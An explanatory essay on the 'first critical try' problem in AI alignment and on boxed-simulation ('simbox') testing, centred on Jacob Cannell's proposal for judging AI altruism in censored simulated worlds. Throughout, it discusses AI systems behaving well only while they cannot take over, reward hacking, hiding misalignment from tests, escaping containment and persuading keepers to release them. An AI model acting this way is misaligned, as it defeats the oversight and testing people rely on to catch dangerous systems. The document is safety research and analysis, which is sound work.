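# Testing AI in boxed simulations as an answer to the no-retries problem

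## Why AI safety may get no second attempt

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, and above all to keep very capable systems from turning against people. In most branches of engineering, people work by trial and error, building something, finding out why it fails, and building it again. Some AI safety researchers think this method would not work for the most powerful AI systems, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to correct the mistake and try again. This claim is called the no-retries problem. One proposed way around it is the boxed simulation, a sealed simulated world in which an AI system lives and acts while people observe it. How much this would help depends on how the problem is defined, and the people who argue about it have often meant different things.

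The worry is about superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its best-known form in June 2022, in a list of 43 points called "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a capable human can do.) He would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought the field was not on course to build even that.

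Point 3 of the list defines the "first critical try" as the first time an AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe is in a position to do so. Yudkowsky did not think alignment was impossible. He wrote that if people could jump back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would find out within a century which of their bright ideas worked. He considered the problem lethal because people cannot go back and try again.

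According to point 10, experiments beforehand may not make up for this because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. A program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs may miss them at night, and daytime tests won't reveal the problem. Alignment unavoidably involves such a shift. Developers can't train a lethally dangerous system by letting it act and correcting its mistakes, because a mistake could kill everyone. They have to train it while it is too weak to do much harm, and whatever it learns then has to hold when it is no longer weak.

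### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky returned to the subject at length in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Together, the two texts yield an argument with five premises.

1. Developers will at some point run an AI system, or a group of systems, with the ability to kill or permanently disempower humanity.
2. If that system turns out to be misaligned and uses the ability, nobody will be in a position to correct the mistake and start again.
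3. Any experiment that people can survive getting wrong must therefore use a system that lacks the ability, or one that has no opportunity to use it.
4. The dangerous system and its situation will differ from those experiments in ways that affect how it behaves.
5. When people understand a thing poorly, their designs for it rarely work the first time they face importantly new conditions.

It follows that a method of alignment could pass every survivable test and still probably fail the first time it counted.

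The first premise is a forecast, the second is nearly a definition, and the third follows from the first two. Most of the argument's critics accept some version of all three. They dispute how large the difference in the fourth premise is, and whether the poor engineering record in the fifth is the right comparison.

Yudkowsky supports the fifth premise with historical cases, beginning with the Viking 1 lander. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could physically repair the lander on Mars, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years of operation, controllers on Earth sent an update to protect the ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that the radio link was a clever remedy for the probe's remoteness but did not make it any less remote, so when an error cut the link,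 the engineers had no way to repair the probe. Retraining, monitoring and off switches serve a similar purpose for AI, but a misaligned system, unlike the lander, may have reasons of its own to disable them.

He supports the fourth premise with an everyday analogy. Nobody decides whom to trust with a billion dollars by lending someone ten dollars and seeing whether they repay it. The borrower would be no cleverer with the billion, but the temptation would be greater, and they would know it. Likewise, an AI that reasons correctly will conclude in a safe experiment that it has no chance of taking over, and its good behaviour there may reflect only that conclusion. The analogy does not prove that an AI would betray anyone, since many people would return the billion, but it does show why good behaviour at low stakes is poor evidence of good behaviour at high stakes. The later AI will also be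 much more intelligent, which makes the evidence weaker still.

Yudkowsky sees a fallacy of composition in the common retort that developers get many tries, since most errors by most AI systems are harmless. Being able to recover from small errors does not make the whole undertaking recoverable. A shoe company can throw away a bad shoe and make another, but the company itself usually gets one chance before the money runs out.

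### Learning something and learning enough

Three claims often appear together in this dispute: that there will be a first critical try, that people can learn nothing useful about alignment before it, and that they will not learn enough. Yudkowsky defends the first and third claims but says he does not hold the second.

The literal wording of the 2022 text supports him, since point 3 accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". In 2026 he illustrated the difference between learning something and learning enough with the Maginot Line, the belt of forts that France built after the First World War. French generals had learned a great deal from that war, and the forts would have won it for them. But in 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the planners had judged a quick attack impractical, and France fell. One commenter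 on *Irretrievability* gave a simpler example: if Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob does not answer her by explaining that selling paintings brings in money.

Still, readers understandably took Yudkowsky to mean that early experiments would teach researchers nothing, rather than not enough. Point 13 of "AGI Ruin" predicts that many alignment problems of superintelligence will not appear at all in systems weak enough to be safe. Yudkowsky granted that researchers could try to provoke such problems early, but said this would help only if they foresaw all the lethal ones, produced them in the laboratory, and found solutions that still worked on the later, more capable system. Someone who thinks those conditions are as hard to meet as he does will expect little from early experiments, even if they accept that such experiments could help in principle.

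### What makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to clarify the vocabulary in a 2024 essay, "On first critical tries in AI alignment". He began with an example that makes the term "critical try" sound less ominous. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water is not poisoned, and will learn nothing from being wrong. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. A critical try is frightening only when there is a serious chance of failure, which the term itself does not imply.

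Carlsmith also pointed out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon by first working through lower-stakes cases that resembled the real one closely enough to make them reasonably confident. He took the main worry to be that developers cannot do this with AI, perhaps because the systems will try to thwart attempts to learn about their motives. That may be so, but it needs a separate argument, because the existence of a first critical try does not establish it.

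Carlsmith used the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to kill or disempower all humans, to say when the critical try happens. People are safe before any AI has this advantage because it could not succeed, but afterwards their safety depends on the AI not choosing to use it. The advantage might belong to a single system, to several that could coordinate, or to many that each grabbed for power at around the same time without coordinating. Carlsmith thought that people could and should prevent any single system from getting it by keeping power spread widely enough. He was less hopeful about groups of systems, since what keeps one superintelligence in check may well be another. He added that developers may not know when a critical try is under way, and that surviving one does not rule out others.

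Yudkowsky argues that a scheme for balancing AIs against each other also has to work the first time. This seems right, because spreading power would not make a total failure recoverable. But spreading power could make total failure a lot less likely, and his argument doesn't help estimate the odds, which anyone deciding whether to proceed would want to know.

"First", like "critical", needs careful definition. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated it as a matter of degree in a comment on *Irretrievability*. Sending a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try. Launching a capsule identical to ten that have already carried crews to the space station and back is hardly one, even if the astronauts are new. He expects the critical moment with AI to be much closer to the first example, partly because each new generation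 of systems changes many things at once, and partly because an AI, unlike a rocket, may be able to work out whether it is being tested.

### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, replied to "AGI Ruin" within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Christiano argued that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failure to study, that they had standards for understanding the insides of AI systems and knew they had not met those standards, and that they could investigate deception before it became lethal.

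Christiano conceded that companies may not be forced to solve alignment until it is too late. Humanity usually solves technical problems because failure forces it to, he wrote, but companies can probably build profitable AI products without solving alignment. He concluded that the lack of retries makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

He also attacked the fourth premise. "AGI Ruin" describes a big leap from safe systems to dangerous ones, but he argued that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, so developers can keep training and correcting systems as intelligence gradually rises. This prediction has held up fairly well. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reported that progress has come through many successive models and has been more incremental than some feared, which lets researchers iterate. Gradual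 progress doesn't remove the problem, however, because a system's options can change abruptly even while its abilities grow smoothly. At some point, a takeover that would have failed becomes one that would succeed. Yudkowsky's French generals also faced a continuous process, as one battalion after another came out of the forest, and they still had no time to rebuild the forts.

In 2022 Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student and later an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that talk of a first critical try plays down trial and error on the non-critical tries. He expected AI systems to attempt deception before they were any good at it, which would give people some chances to catch it and improve their methods. When the remark resurfaced under *Irretrievability*, he wrote that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. That probability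 depends heavily on what people have done with earlier, weaker systems: research on aligning and controlling them, work to make the world harder to attack, and getting as much useful labour from them as possible. The cycle repeats a limited number of times, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AI systems that can manage the situation from then on.

This picture is simple enough to write down. Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe in the first dangerous round, p₂ the chance in the second given survival of the first, and so on up to the last round, n. Then

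probability of getting through = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Kokotajlo offered a worked case: two critical tries, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failure. The chance of getting through both is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 percent, so failure is already the likelier outcome. Now suppose that preparation with weaker systems halves the risk in each round, to one in six. The chance of survival becomes 5/6 × 5/6, about 69 percent. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show how both camps can be right about something. Several moderately risky rounds add up to a very risky whole, as the pessimists say, and the whole is sensitive to what people learn between rounds, as Marks says. (Kokotajlo himself is no optimist. Once he allows for secrecy, poor understanding and the race between companies, he puts the chance of failure on their present plans at 80 or 90 percent.)

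### Catching errors early

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a strategy that relies openly on trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model as best they can and audit it at several points. They look for signs of bad intent in its internal workings, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and read its written reasoning where it produces any. If they find a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the training to before the trouble started, change something and train again. They repeat this until the warnings stop, then release the model and keep monitoring it.

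The strategy is a bet that the loop will produce a model with no warning signs after fairly few rounds, and that such a model will very probably be aligned. Anthropic reported a modest example of the loop. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a coding task without properly doing it, and changes to the training reduced the problem without removing it. The company also reported that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because misalignment that escaped every test would be recorded only if it became visible after release, and a system waiting for a better opportunity would try to keep it hidden.

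The essay acknowledges two limits to this strategy. First, each round of the loop favours models that don't set off the alarms, whether because they are aligned or because they are evasive. Anthropic thought it plausible that developers with half a dozen or more excellent and varied tests could run the loop thousands of times before this mattered much, but with two or three tests and bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. Second, the strategy is meant for systems at about the level of human experts. Once systems reason far better than people do, the loop may never settle, and if it does, the result deserves less trust. Anthropic hopes that by then, trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability will be doing much of the safety research.

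The bumpers strategy concedes much of the no-retries argument. It aims to ensure that people can still catch and correct the first systems able to do great harm, and it relies on those systems to help with the step to superintelligence. This is a large gain if the early systems really are aligned, but if they only appear to be, people will have handed the hardest part of the problem to misaligned systems.

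### How much carries over

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, commented under *Irretrievability* that both sides agree safe trials teach something about dangerous systems, but disagree about how much. He did not think Yudkowsky's historical cases could settle that question for AI. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, had made a similar point to Yudkowsky, that conditions always differ but often in ways that do not matter. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky's reply amounts to saying that going from harmless AI to superintelligence is nothing like taking a machine to Australia, and that one difference of the wrong kind is enough to be fatal.

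Neither side can put a number on how well an AI's behaviour will carry over from the last safe condition to the first dangerous one, because nobody can measure this in advance without taking the risk the measurement was supposed to avoid. Researchers can measure how well behaviour carries over between safe conditions, by training a model in one setting, testing it in another, and repeating this with more capable models. The results can narrow estimates of the transfer to dangerous conditions, but how far depends on how closely the safe conditions resemble the dangerous one.

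Kokotajlo observed that people can avoid depending on a first critical try either by adding enough safeguards that failure is no longer catastrophic, or by running tests realistic enough that the real situation is no longer a first. A boxed simulation is meant to do both in the same experiment. Developers would place a capable AI system in a simulated world, withhold facts about our own world, and let the system grow up, gain power and face temptations that are real within the simulation. If it became a tyrant, it would rule only simulated inhabitants, and the developers could stop the run, change the design and start again. Jacob Cannell's "simbox" is the most detailed plan of this kind. Such a simulation would give alignment research the retries that Yudkowsky says it lacks, provided that what a system does with power inside is a good guide to what it, or another system of the same design,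 would do with power outside.

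## How a boxed simulation test would work

The idea of building AI inside a simulated world for safety goes back at least to a 2009 talk by the philosopher David Chalmers. He was discussing the intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems design better and better AI systems until they produce a superintelligence. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, records his opinion of four ways to get there. He called direct programming "really hard" and machine learning "still hard", and he thought that copying a human brain into software would not lead to anything much cleverer. He favored simulated evolution. Evolution needs an environment, and Chalmers argued that a virtual one, which people could speed up and watch, would be both the safest and the most plausible. He added a rule, "no red pills", named after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that wakes people from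 a simulation.

Chalmers worked the idea out in a 2010 paper, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". Researchers would watch AI systems in many virtual environments, decide whether the systems were benign, and only then consider giving them access to our world. Ideally, no information would leak out in the meantime. Chalmers conceded that this ideal is impossible, or at least pointless, because observing a simulated world lets information out of it. A superintelligence that could talk to its keepers would persuade them to release it, and one that had only read human writing could work out how to influence anybody watching. Researchers would therefore have to control what leaks in as well as what leaks out, and even this would probably fail against a superintelligence that wanted to escape. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, because he thought them almost certainly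 safer than giving the systems physical bodies.

If the systems turned out well, Chalmers would lower the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the systems to real-world machinery. The systems released would be the same ones people had been watching.

Jacob Cannell proposed something similar in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010). He suggested raising a community of AIs that believe they are human, and have good reason to, which he called "the Matrix in reverse". People working on AI safety usually assumed that an AI would know what it is and that humans exist. The operators could pause and rewind the simulated world, and listen to any inhabitant's inner monologue as speech. The inhabitants would also do work such as research on faster computers, and Cannell imagined eventually promoting the best and most ethical of them into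 our world.

One reader objected that many humans are unfriendly to other humans, and another that people mostly treat near equals well but behave worse as their power grows. Cannell answered that most people are friendly and that designers would have a good deal of control over such traits. That doesn't answer the objection about power, since a mind that is friendly among equals can become tyrannical once it rules over others. His later design tests for this by putting the AI in a position of power and recording what happens.

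### Measuring altruism

Cannell published that design in September 2022 in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and "simbox" is short for "simulation sandbox". Cannell expected deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, to produce AGI soon. He also expected AGI to be fairly human in character, because he thought deep learning was in effect reverse engineering the brain. His argument for testing depends on neither forecast. Carmakers simulate crashes and governments simulate nuclear explosions, and he argued that it would be strange to take less care with something more dangerous. AI research had also advanced through benchmarks, shared tests on which rival designs compete, and he wanted one for altruism.

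Developers first choose an architecture, meaning the design of a learning system and its training procedure. They then place several untrained agents with this architecture in a simulated world, where the agents grow up, learn to speak, make friends and enemies, and try to stay alive. Cannell compares the setting to multiplayer survival games, in which players must master tools and cooperate because the environment is harsh. People might need to take part at first, perhaps by controlling a few characters who guide the first generation, but he considers human players a risk because they have their own motives.

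The simulated world has no computers and little technology of any kind, partly so that the agents lack the ideas they would need to suspect a simulation. Developers still want to know whether agents built on a given architecture are clever enough to invent things, and what they do with dangerous inventions, so Cannell proposes replacing technology with magic. A well-made system of magic is a hard puzzle, and agents have good reason to work on it because the solutions help them survive. The designers can also compress centuries of technical progress into a few discoveries. One spell can stand in for a nuclear weapon, and another, which brings back the dead, for uploading, the copying of a mind into a computer.

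An agent that shares its food when there is plenty reveals very little about its alignment, so the designers create conflicts of interest. Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent steers the world where others would steer it if they could. He gives no precise formula but suggests thinking of a weighted sum of dot products. Suppose an agent values three possible outcomes at 3, −1 and 0, and its neighbour values them at 2, −2 and 1. A dot product multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 6 + 2 + 0 = 8, so the two want broadly the same things. If the neighbour's values were −2, 2 and 1, the total would be −8, and the agent would tend to hurt the neighbour by pursuing its own goals. A full measure would add up these totals for everyone affected, weighting each person and discounting the distant future.

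Nobody can observe these values directly, so panels of human judges estimate them from what the agents do. Unlike people judging character in ordinary life, the judges can also search an agent's past and present thoughts. For example, they can find out whether it spared a rival from pity or because it expected the rival to be useful later. The developers pick the panels at random, combine the scores and correct for differences between judges. To assess more behavior than people can watch, they also train narrow AI programs to predict the human ratings.

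The agents never receive the scores. Most AI training rewards a system for behaviour that people approve of, which risks teaching it to seek approval. An agent in a simbox cannot learn that generosity earns a higher score, because it doesn't know it is being scored. The developers do use the scores to decide which architectures to keep, so selection still happens between rounds, but no agent can adapt to the judging during its own life.

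Cannell expects the scores to fluctuate while the agents are young, and he would not penalize a design whose agents are selfish when young but generous as adults. Developers would therefore test each design many times, at different ages and levels of ability. He hopes the results will show regular patterns in how altruism changes as a design gets more computing power and experience, and that developers can use those patterns to predict how larger versions will behave.

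The developers then revise the architecture and run the worlds again. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also studies brain-like AI, distinguished two ways of doing this. Developers might have strong theoretical reasons to expect an aligned system and use the simbox to check the theory, or they might have no such reasons and adjust the training until the results look good. Byrnes much prefers the first, because the simulation will differ from reality in many ways, and only people who understand why a design works can tell which differences matter. Cannell replied that theory would be ideal but that most progress in deep learning has come from tinkering. Byrnes thought Cannell was underrating his own work, since Cannell has definite ideas about how altruism should arise and how it could fail, and so knows what to look for.

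### Testing the design and leaving the agents inside

Chalmers's plan and Cannell's 2010 plan both end with the release of an agent that has passed every test. In Cannell's 2022 version, agents generally spend their whole lives inside the simulation, and the developers use them to learn about the architecture. Once a design has done well enough, the developers use it to train a new system, once, in the real world. The new system learns about our world from the start and has no memories of a simulated one. Cannell counts this final run as the main extra expense, since any developer would pay for the exploratory runs anyway. The most disputed part of the plan is whether the new system would turn out like the simulated agents.

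The distinction rests on Cannell's account of what makes an agent capable: the computing power used for learning over its lifetime, the quality and quantity of what it learns from, and its architecture. In a simbox, researchers improve the architecture while keeping the other two low, especially the knowledge available to the agent. Cannell asks readers to imagine the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann growing up in a village around 400 BCE. At best he would become a Plato, and more likely a farmer. Similarly, an agent with an architecture that would be dangerous after learning from the whole internet could be fairly harmless in a fantasy village, but might still show the same tendency to help others or use them.

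One critic objected in 2023 that real life contains simulations while the simulated world does not, so a system trained inside would be unprepared for the world outside. Cannell replied that the simulation tests an architecture rather than a particular trained system. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, worked on encyclopedia articles, news, video and the game of Go, with new training for each use but no new design. He expects a good architecture for altruism to carry over in the same way, and offers the human genome as evidence. It has hardly changed in two thousand years, and people who grow up among computers seem about as capable of love as people were then.

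The analogy clarifies his claim but is weaker as evidence for it. Researchers knew that the transformer worked on video because they trained it on video and looked at the results. They could also have recovered if it had failed. A human child in any century grows up among humans of similar ability, unlike an AI that outgrew everyone around it.

In Cannell's proposal, how much of an agent may leave the simulation depends on the balance of risk and reward. For most agents, only a score or nothing would come out, but a sufficiently promising agent might be transferred whole, and elsewhere in the post he writes of agents that "graduate". The testing plan does not require any agent to graduate, however. Peter McCluskey's *Blog post review* (2022) describes the procedure as a series of increasingly sophisticated simboxes, each with a new instance of the AGI, followed by a final version that developers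 train and release in the real world.

### From a text game to a kingdom

The simplest useful simbox could be a text role-playing game. Each agent types what it wants to do or say, and a language model that runs the world writes back what the agent sees and hears. The next most complex would be something like *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. The most elaborate versions would usually be fantasy worlds that look as real to their inhabitants as the Matrix does in the film. Human authors would write the history, cultures and laws of magic, and the software would fill in details such as streets and shopkeepers as agents came across them.

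The software running such a world needs to work out in detail only what some agent is looking at, and can keep a rough summary of the rest, as many video games do. Cannell also argues that the physics does not have to match ours, because intelligence and concern for others can exist under many kinds of physical laws. A simulation of a nuclear weapon, by contrast, has to get the physics exactly right. The agents' minds can run separately from the physics of their world, so that an agent who dissected a body would find no working brain in it. This separation reduces the computing the simulation needs and makes it harder for agents to tamper with their own minds. Chalmers considered a similar arrangement in 2010.

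Each world would have two kinds of inhabitants. Learning agents have minds of their own and are the subjects of the test, while the world software plays the background characters, much as a novelist does. Background characters take little compute, so Cannell thinks a world can have as many as it needs. He would also run many worlds at once, stopping those where nothing informative was happening and copying those where agents were learning quickly.

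McCluskey was less sure that a simulated society would be large and rich enough. He thought a small village would probably expose many kinds of psychopathy, but testing how an AI treats outsiders would take a larger society. A world with few resources might also make its agents less ambitious than they would be in ours. Cannell agreed that the tests need enough other agents, of sufficient quality and variety, but expected efficient training to produce large populations anyway, because it runs many agents in parallel that share most of their memory.

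A commenter under McCluskey's review raised the more basic objection that the test is not much use unless the AI deals with intelligent, humanlike agents. The commenter did not expect anyone to have such agents without first uploading human minds. Language models have weakened this objection since 2022, because they can play a convincing villager for a long conversation. But a convincing villager may not have interests of its own, and an altruism test measures how an agent treats the interests of others. The learning agents in Cannell's plan do have such interests, but they all come from designs that are still under test, so a selfish architecture might face mostly selfish neighbours.

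### The victor's choice

Small tests of character don't show what an agent would do with great power, so the most promising designs go on to a final test in simulated worlds that Cannell calls "eschatonic", from the theological word for the end of the world. The agents grow up, discover stronger and stronger magic and compete until one of them has power over everything. The victor must then choose between giving up its own life to bring all the other agents back with lasting power, and ruling forever while they stay dead.

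McCluskey wrote that a good simbox would show clearly whether an AI helps other agents or sets out to conquer the world. Cannell corrected him, saying that an altruistic agent might conquer the world to stop a worse one from doing so, and that its behavior afterwards is what matters. Cannell uses the choice between sacrifice and rule as a stand-in for whether a real superintelligence will look after people even if it has to give up a great deal.

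Requiring the victor's death makes this a severe test, and perhaps an odd one. Most decisions a powerful AI would face involve no such sacrifice, so an agent that failed could still have made a decent ruler. An agent could also pass for the wrong reason, such as grief or a desire for glory, so the judges would have to read the victor's thoughts as well as record its decision.

Cannell has another check that relies less on human judges. At the last moment, the developers take copies of all the losing agents, living and dead, out of several worlds that have been running in parallel. They let the losers look over the worlds that the various winners have made, with the power to observe anything in them, and ask each loser which one it would like to live in. He compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from auction theory that charges each bidder for the harm its presence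 does to the others. Applied to a winner, the idea is to measure

effect on others = sum, over everyone else, of (value to them of the world the winner made − value to them of the world without the winner's decision).

A positive total means that the others are better off because of what the winner did. The losers are well placed to judge this because they know what they wanted and do not have to guess what a human panel would admire. However, their choices only rank the worlds on offer. If every winner in the batch was a tyrant, the losers would choose the mildest tyranny, and developers who looked only at each world's popularity would give that winner the highest score. Developers would need to include a comparison world of known quality, perhaps one that no agent had conquered.

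### How a selfish learner is supposed to become an altruist

Testing AIs in a simbox doesn't produce an altruistic one. Cannell made this point before the 2022 post appeared, by comparing simboxes with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image-recognition programs. ImageNet showed which programs were best, but somebody still had to invent a good one. Cannell's candidate for the altruism benchmark draws on how he thinks children grow up.

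An infant cannot start out as an altruist, because it does not yet know that other people exist. It needs some other reason to explore and learn, and Cannell chooses empowerment, roughly the wish to have many future options. Researchers define empowerment as the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes, which measures how much the agent's choices affect what happens to it. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. A traveller who can reach any of eight towns has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while a prisoner who ends up in the same cell whatever she does has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will look after its health, acquire skills and make allies, because these help with nearly any later goal. Cannell acknowledges that seeking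 empowerment is also obviously dangerous.

While pursuing its own power, the agent has to predict the people around it, and to predict them well it has to learn what they want. Somewhere in its network there is now a model of other people's interests. The last stage of the plan connects that model to the agent's own goals, so that by adulthood it works for others. Cannell describes the change in words, but in symbols it looks roughly like this:

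goal = (1 − λ) × own empowerment + λ × (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ).

V₁ is the agent's estimate of how well things are going for the first of the others, and so on. The weights w₁ to wₙ set how much each of them counts. Cannell would give more weight to those who are themselves altruistic, so that selfish agents could not simply exploit the altruists. λ is close to 0 in infancy and rises to about 1 by maturity. The timing matters because the agent stops learning before it understands anybody if λ rises too early, and becomes a powerful adult while still selfish if λ rises too late.

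The hard part is connecting the agent's goals to its model of other people's interests, because that model forms by itself among billions of artificial neurons and nobody can say beforehand where it will be. Cannell thinks that evolution solved the same problem by what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. Babies are born with a crude detector in an old part of the brain that responds to anything like a smiley face. Later a much better face recogniser forms in the cortex, and because it is active at the same moments as the crude detector, the old circuit can find and connect to it. A crude detector for signs of other people's feelings, such as tears and tone of voice, could connect an agent's goals to its model of those people in the same way. Cannell prefers a short cut in which developers train some early agents, find the relevant circuits with tools for inspecting neural networks,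 trim them, and build them into the next generation as the crude detector.

Byrnes thought this was broadly the right track, and has worked on similar ideas, but he doubted it would be that simple. He guessed that human social instincts consist of about thirty separate reactions, while he took Cannell to expect about five, and he did not think neuroscientists had identified them. Cannell replied that working out these mechanisms and testing them in simulation is much of the research project. McCluskey shared Byrnes's worry, because evolution may have spent half a billion years finding the small genetic nudges that turn a learning brain into a caring one. Developers could search for substitutes by trial and error in simboxes, but he feared this would take a prohibitive amount of computing power.

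Byrnes also questioned the goal itself. Cannell would have a mature AI work mainly to empower other people, so that it wouldn't have to learn every detail of human values. The theory is that people with more options are better placed to get whatever they want. But people use up options to get the things they care about, as when they spend their savings on a wedding. Byrnes argued that an AI that always wants people to have power later will never want them to use it, and might even remove their wish to do so. If automatic contracts turned out to coordinate people better than trust and friendship do, such an AI could decide that people would be more powerful without any feelings of friendship.

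Cannell replied that the AI's goal could be tied to a fixed date. An AI that tries to maximise human power as of 2048 has no reason to care what people do with that power in 2049. He would add a learned model of what people want in the short term, and a cautious definition of humanity that rules out remaking people to suit the goal. Byrnes agreed that the fixed date would remove this problem. His wider objection still applies, because he expects any training procedure to produce an AI that wants something a little different from what the designers intended. He would rather ask whether people would be happy with what they actually get. A simbox is at least suited to that question, since the judges assess the agent that training actually produced.

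Another doubt concerns who counts as "others". Before the post came out, a critic told Cannell that a simple animatronic robot gives people a strong impression of being alive, and that an AI devoted to empowering such robots would be making a mistake. Cannell saw the human habit of caring about animals and even imaginary beings as a side effect of a very general, perhaps overly general, mechanism for altruism. This explanation is reasonable, but developers would still have to decide how much of that habit they want. They could test for it quite easily by filling a world with puppets and seeing whether the agents neglect their neighbours.

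Judges may be less able to read the agents' thoughts than Cannell's description suggests. He expects brainlike agents to have an inner monologue that people can follow. Byrnes reported that his own monologue is full of made-up terms nobody else would understand, and that the same words in it can accompany very different thoughts. He wanted researchers to pursue the idea without counting on it. McCluskey saw no particular reason why the monologue of an agent from a simulated world should translate easily into English. He wanted good translation partly because human altruism is mixed with a wish to look good, so agents designed to copy it might be generous mainly when they expect somebody to notice.

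### One test from start to score

In an invented example, a team has an architecture called Design A, in which concern for others takes over from self-interest at about the age of twenty. The team builds a simulated valley with three villages and a river, and puts in thirty learning agents and three hundred background characters. One of the learning agents, Ansa, grows up in the highest village. At nineteen she works out a spell that draws water from rock, tells nobody how it works, and makes a good living selling the water.

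Four years later the designers send a drought. People in the lowest village, where Ansa has no family, begin to starve. She will lose her income if she teaches them the spell, and nobody will blame her if she does nothing, because nobody there knows that she could help. She walks to the village and teaches them.

On her behaviour alone she would score very well. The judges then read the record of her thoughts and find that she pitied the children but also expected the villagers to make her their chief. Three judges give her 7, 2 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The first usually marks two points higher than the rest of the panel and the second two points lower, so the corrected scores are 5, 4 and 4, with an average of 4.3. This average is added to several dozen other scores from her life, most of them for less dramatic occasions.

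The valley eventually goes to war over a buried source of magic. Ansa wins, and the source offers her a choice between her own life and everyone else's. She keeps her life. The team copies the twenty-nine losers and shows the copies her world and the worlds of four other winners. Only two of the copies choose hers.

One tyrant is little evidence about a design, so the team runs Design A in 100 worlds. The victor gives up its life in 60 of them and keeps power in 40. The judges review the records of those 40 and find that 30 of the victors, like Ansa, had mastered strong magic before they cared much about anyone else. The team therefore moves the change from self-interest to concern for others earlier, to age twelve, and runs this new Design B in another 100 worlds.

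In 15 of the runs, nobody learns enough magic to win. Of the 85 victors in the others, 70 give up their lives, or 82 percent, up from 60 percent with Design A. Design B is kinder than Design A but learns a bit more slowly, and Cannell expects every practical design to face this trade-off. Nobody would want to release a design that seizes the world in 18 percent of its victories, so the team goes back to work. It has now seen 55 victors choose to rule for ever, and has lost only time and money outside the simulation.

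### Unlimited tries

In the spring of 2023, *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* raised the no-retries problem on the forum LessWrong, citing Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" and observing that software almost never works on the first test. Cannell answered that the obvious solution is to use methods that allow "unlimited critical tries without serious consequences", as engineers in other fields already do with simulations. A few months later, *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* (2023) called for a large open-source project to build simboxes, which it said would also allow "unlimited retries" for testing alignment techniques.

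Another reader objected to Cannell's wording, since a try that people can survive getting wrong is by definition not a critical one. That is correct on Yudkowsky's definition, so a simbox cannot abolish the first critical try. The final training run in the real world would still be one if the resulting system were powerful enough. But a simbox could provide any number of rehearsals in which the agents, unlike the AI in an ordinary safety test, believe they have the power to take over. Yudkowsky compares ordinary safety testing to lending someone ten dollars to see whether they can be trusted with a billion, whereas Ansa believed she had the equivalent of the billion.

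McCluskey grew more doubtful about the post's broader claims as he analysed them. He expected the approach to fail by default, either because simulation would cost too much to be competitive or because developers would release systems after too little testing. He had also been pessimistic about keeping AI in boxes, but the post changed his mind about the value of simulated tests. He later wrote that the simbox idea seems a valuable guide to safe testing "even if the rest of the post turns out to be wrong". The test is fairly independent of the post's other claims because the judges score what agents do and think, regardless of how they came to be that way. A team that rejected everything Cannell says about the brain could still put its own architecture into the valley and see who ends up ruling it.

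## Keeping knowledge of the outside world out

The judges learned something about Ansa when she taught a starving village her spell, because she did not know that anyone was watching. If she had suspected that people outside her world were reading her thoughts and would discard selfish designs, she might have shared the spell to please them. She would also have had a reason to look for a way out. Developers hope to remove both motives by censoring, which means keeping facts about our world, computers and AI out of what the system learns, so that it takes its simulated world to be the whole of reality.

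Cannell's design depends more on keeping outside knowledge from the AI than on the software barriers around the simulation. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he describes a simbox as also being a sandbox in the computer-security sense, a closed environment for running untrusted code. But he admits that it could be hard to contain a moderately superhuman system that knew it was in a simulation, had absorbed much of the internet and could manipulate people. He thinks the bigger problem is that this knowledge could spoil the test, and he advises against putting such a system in a simbox.

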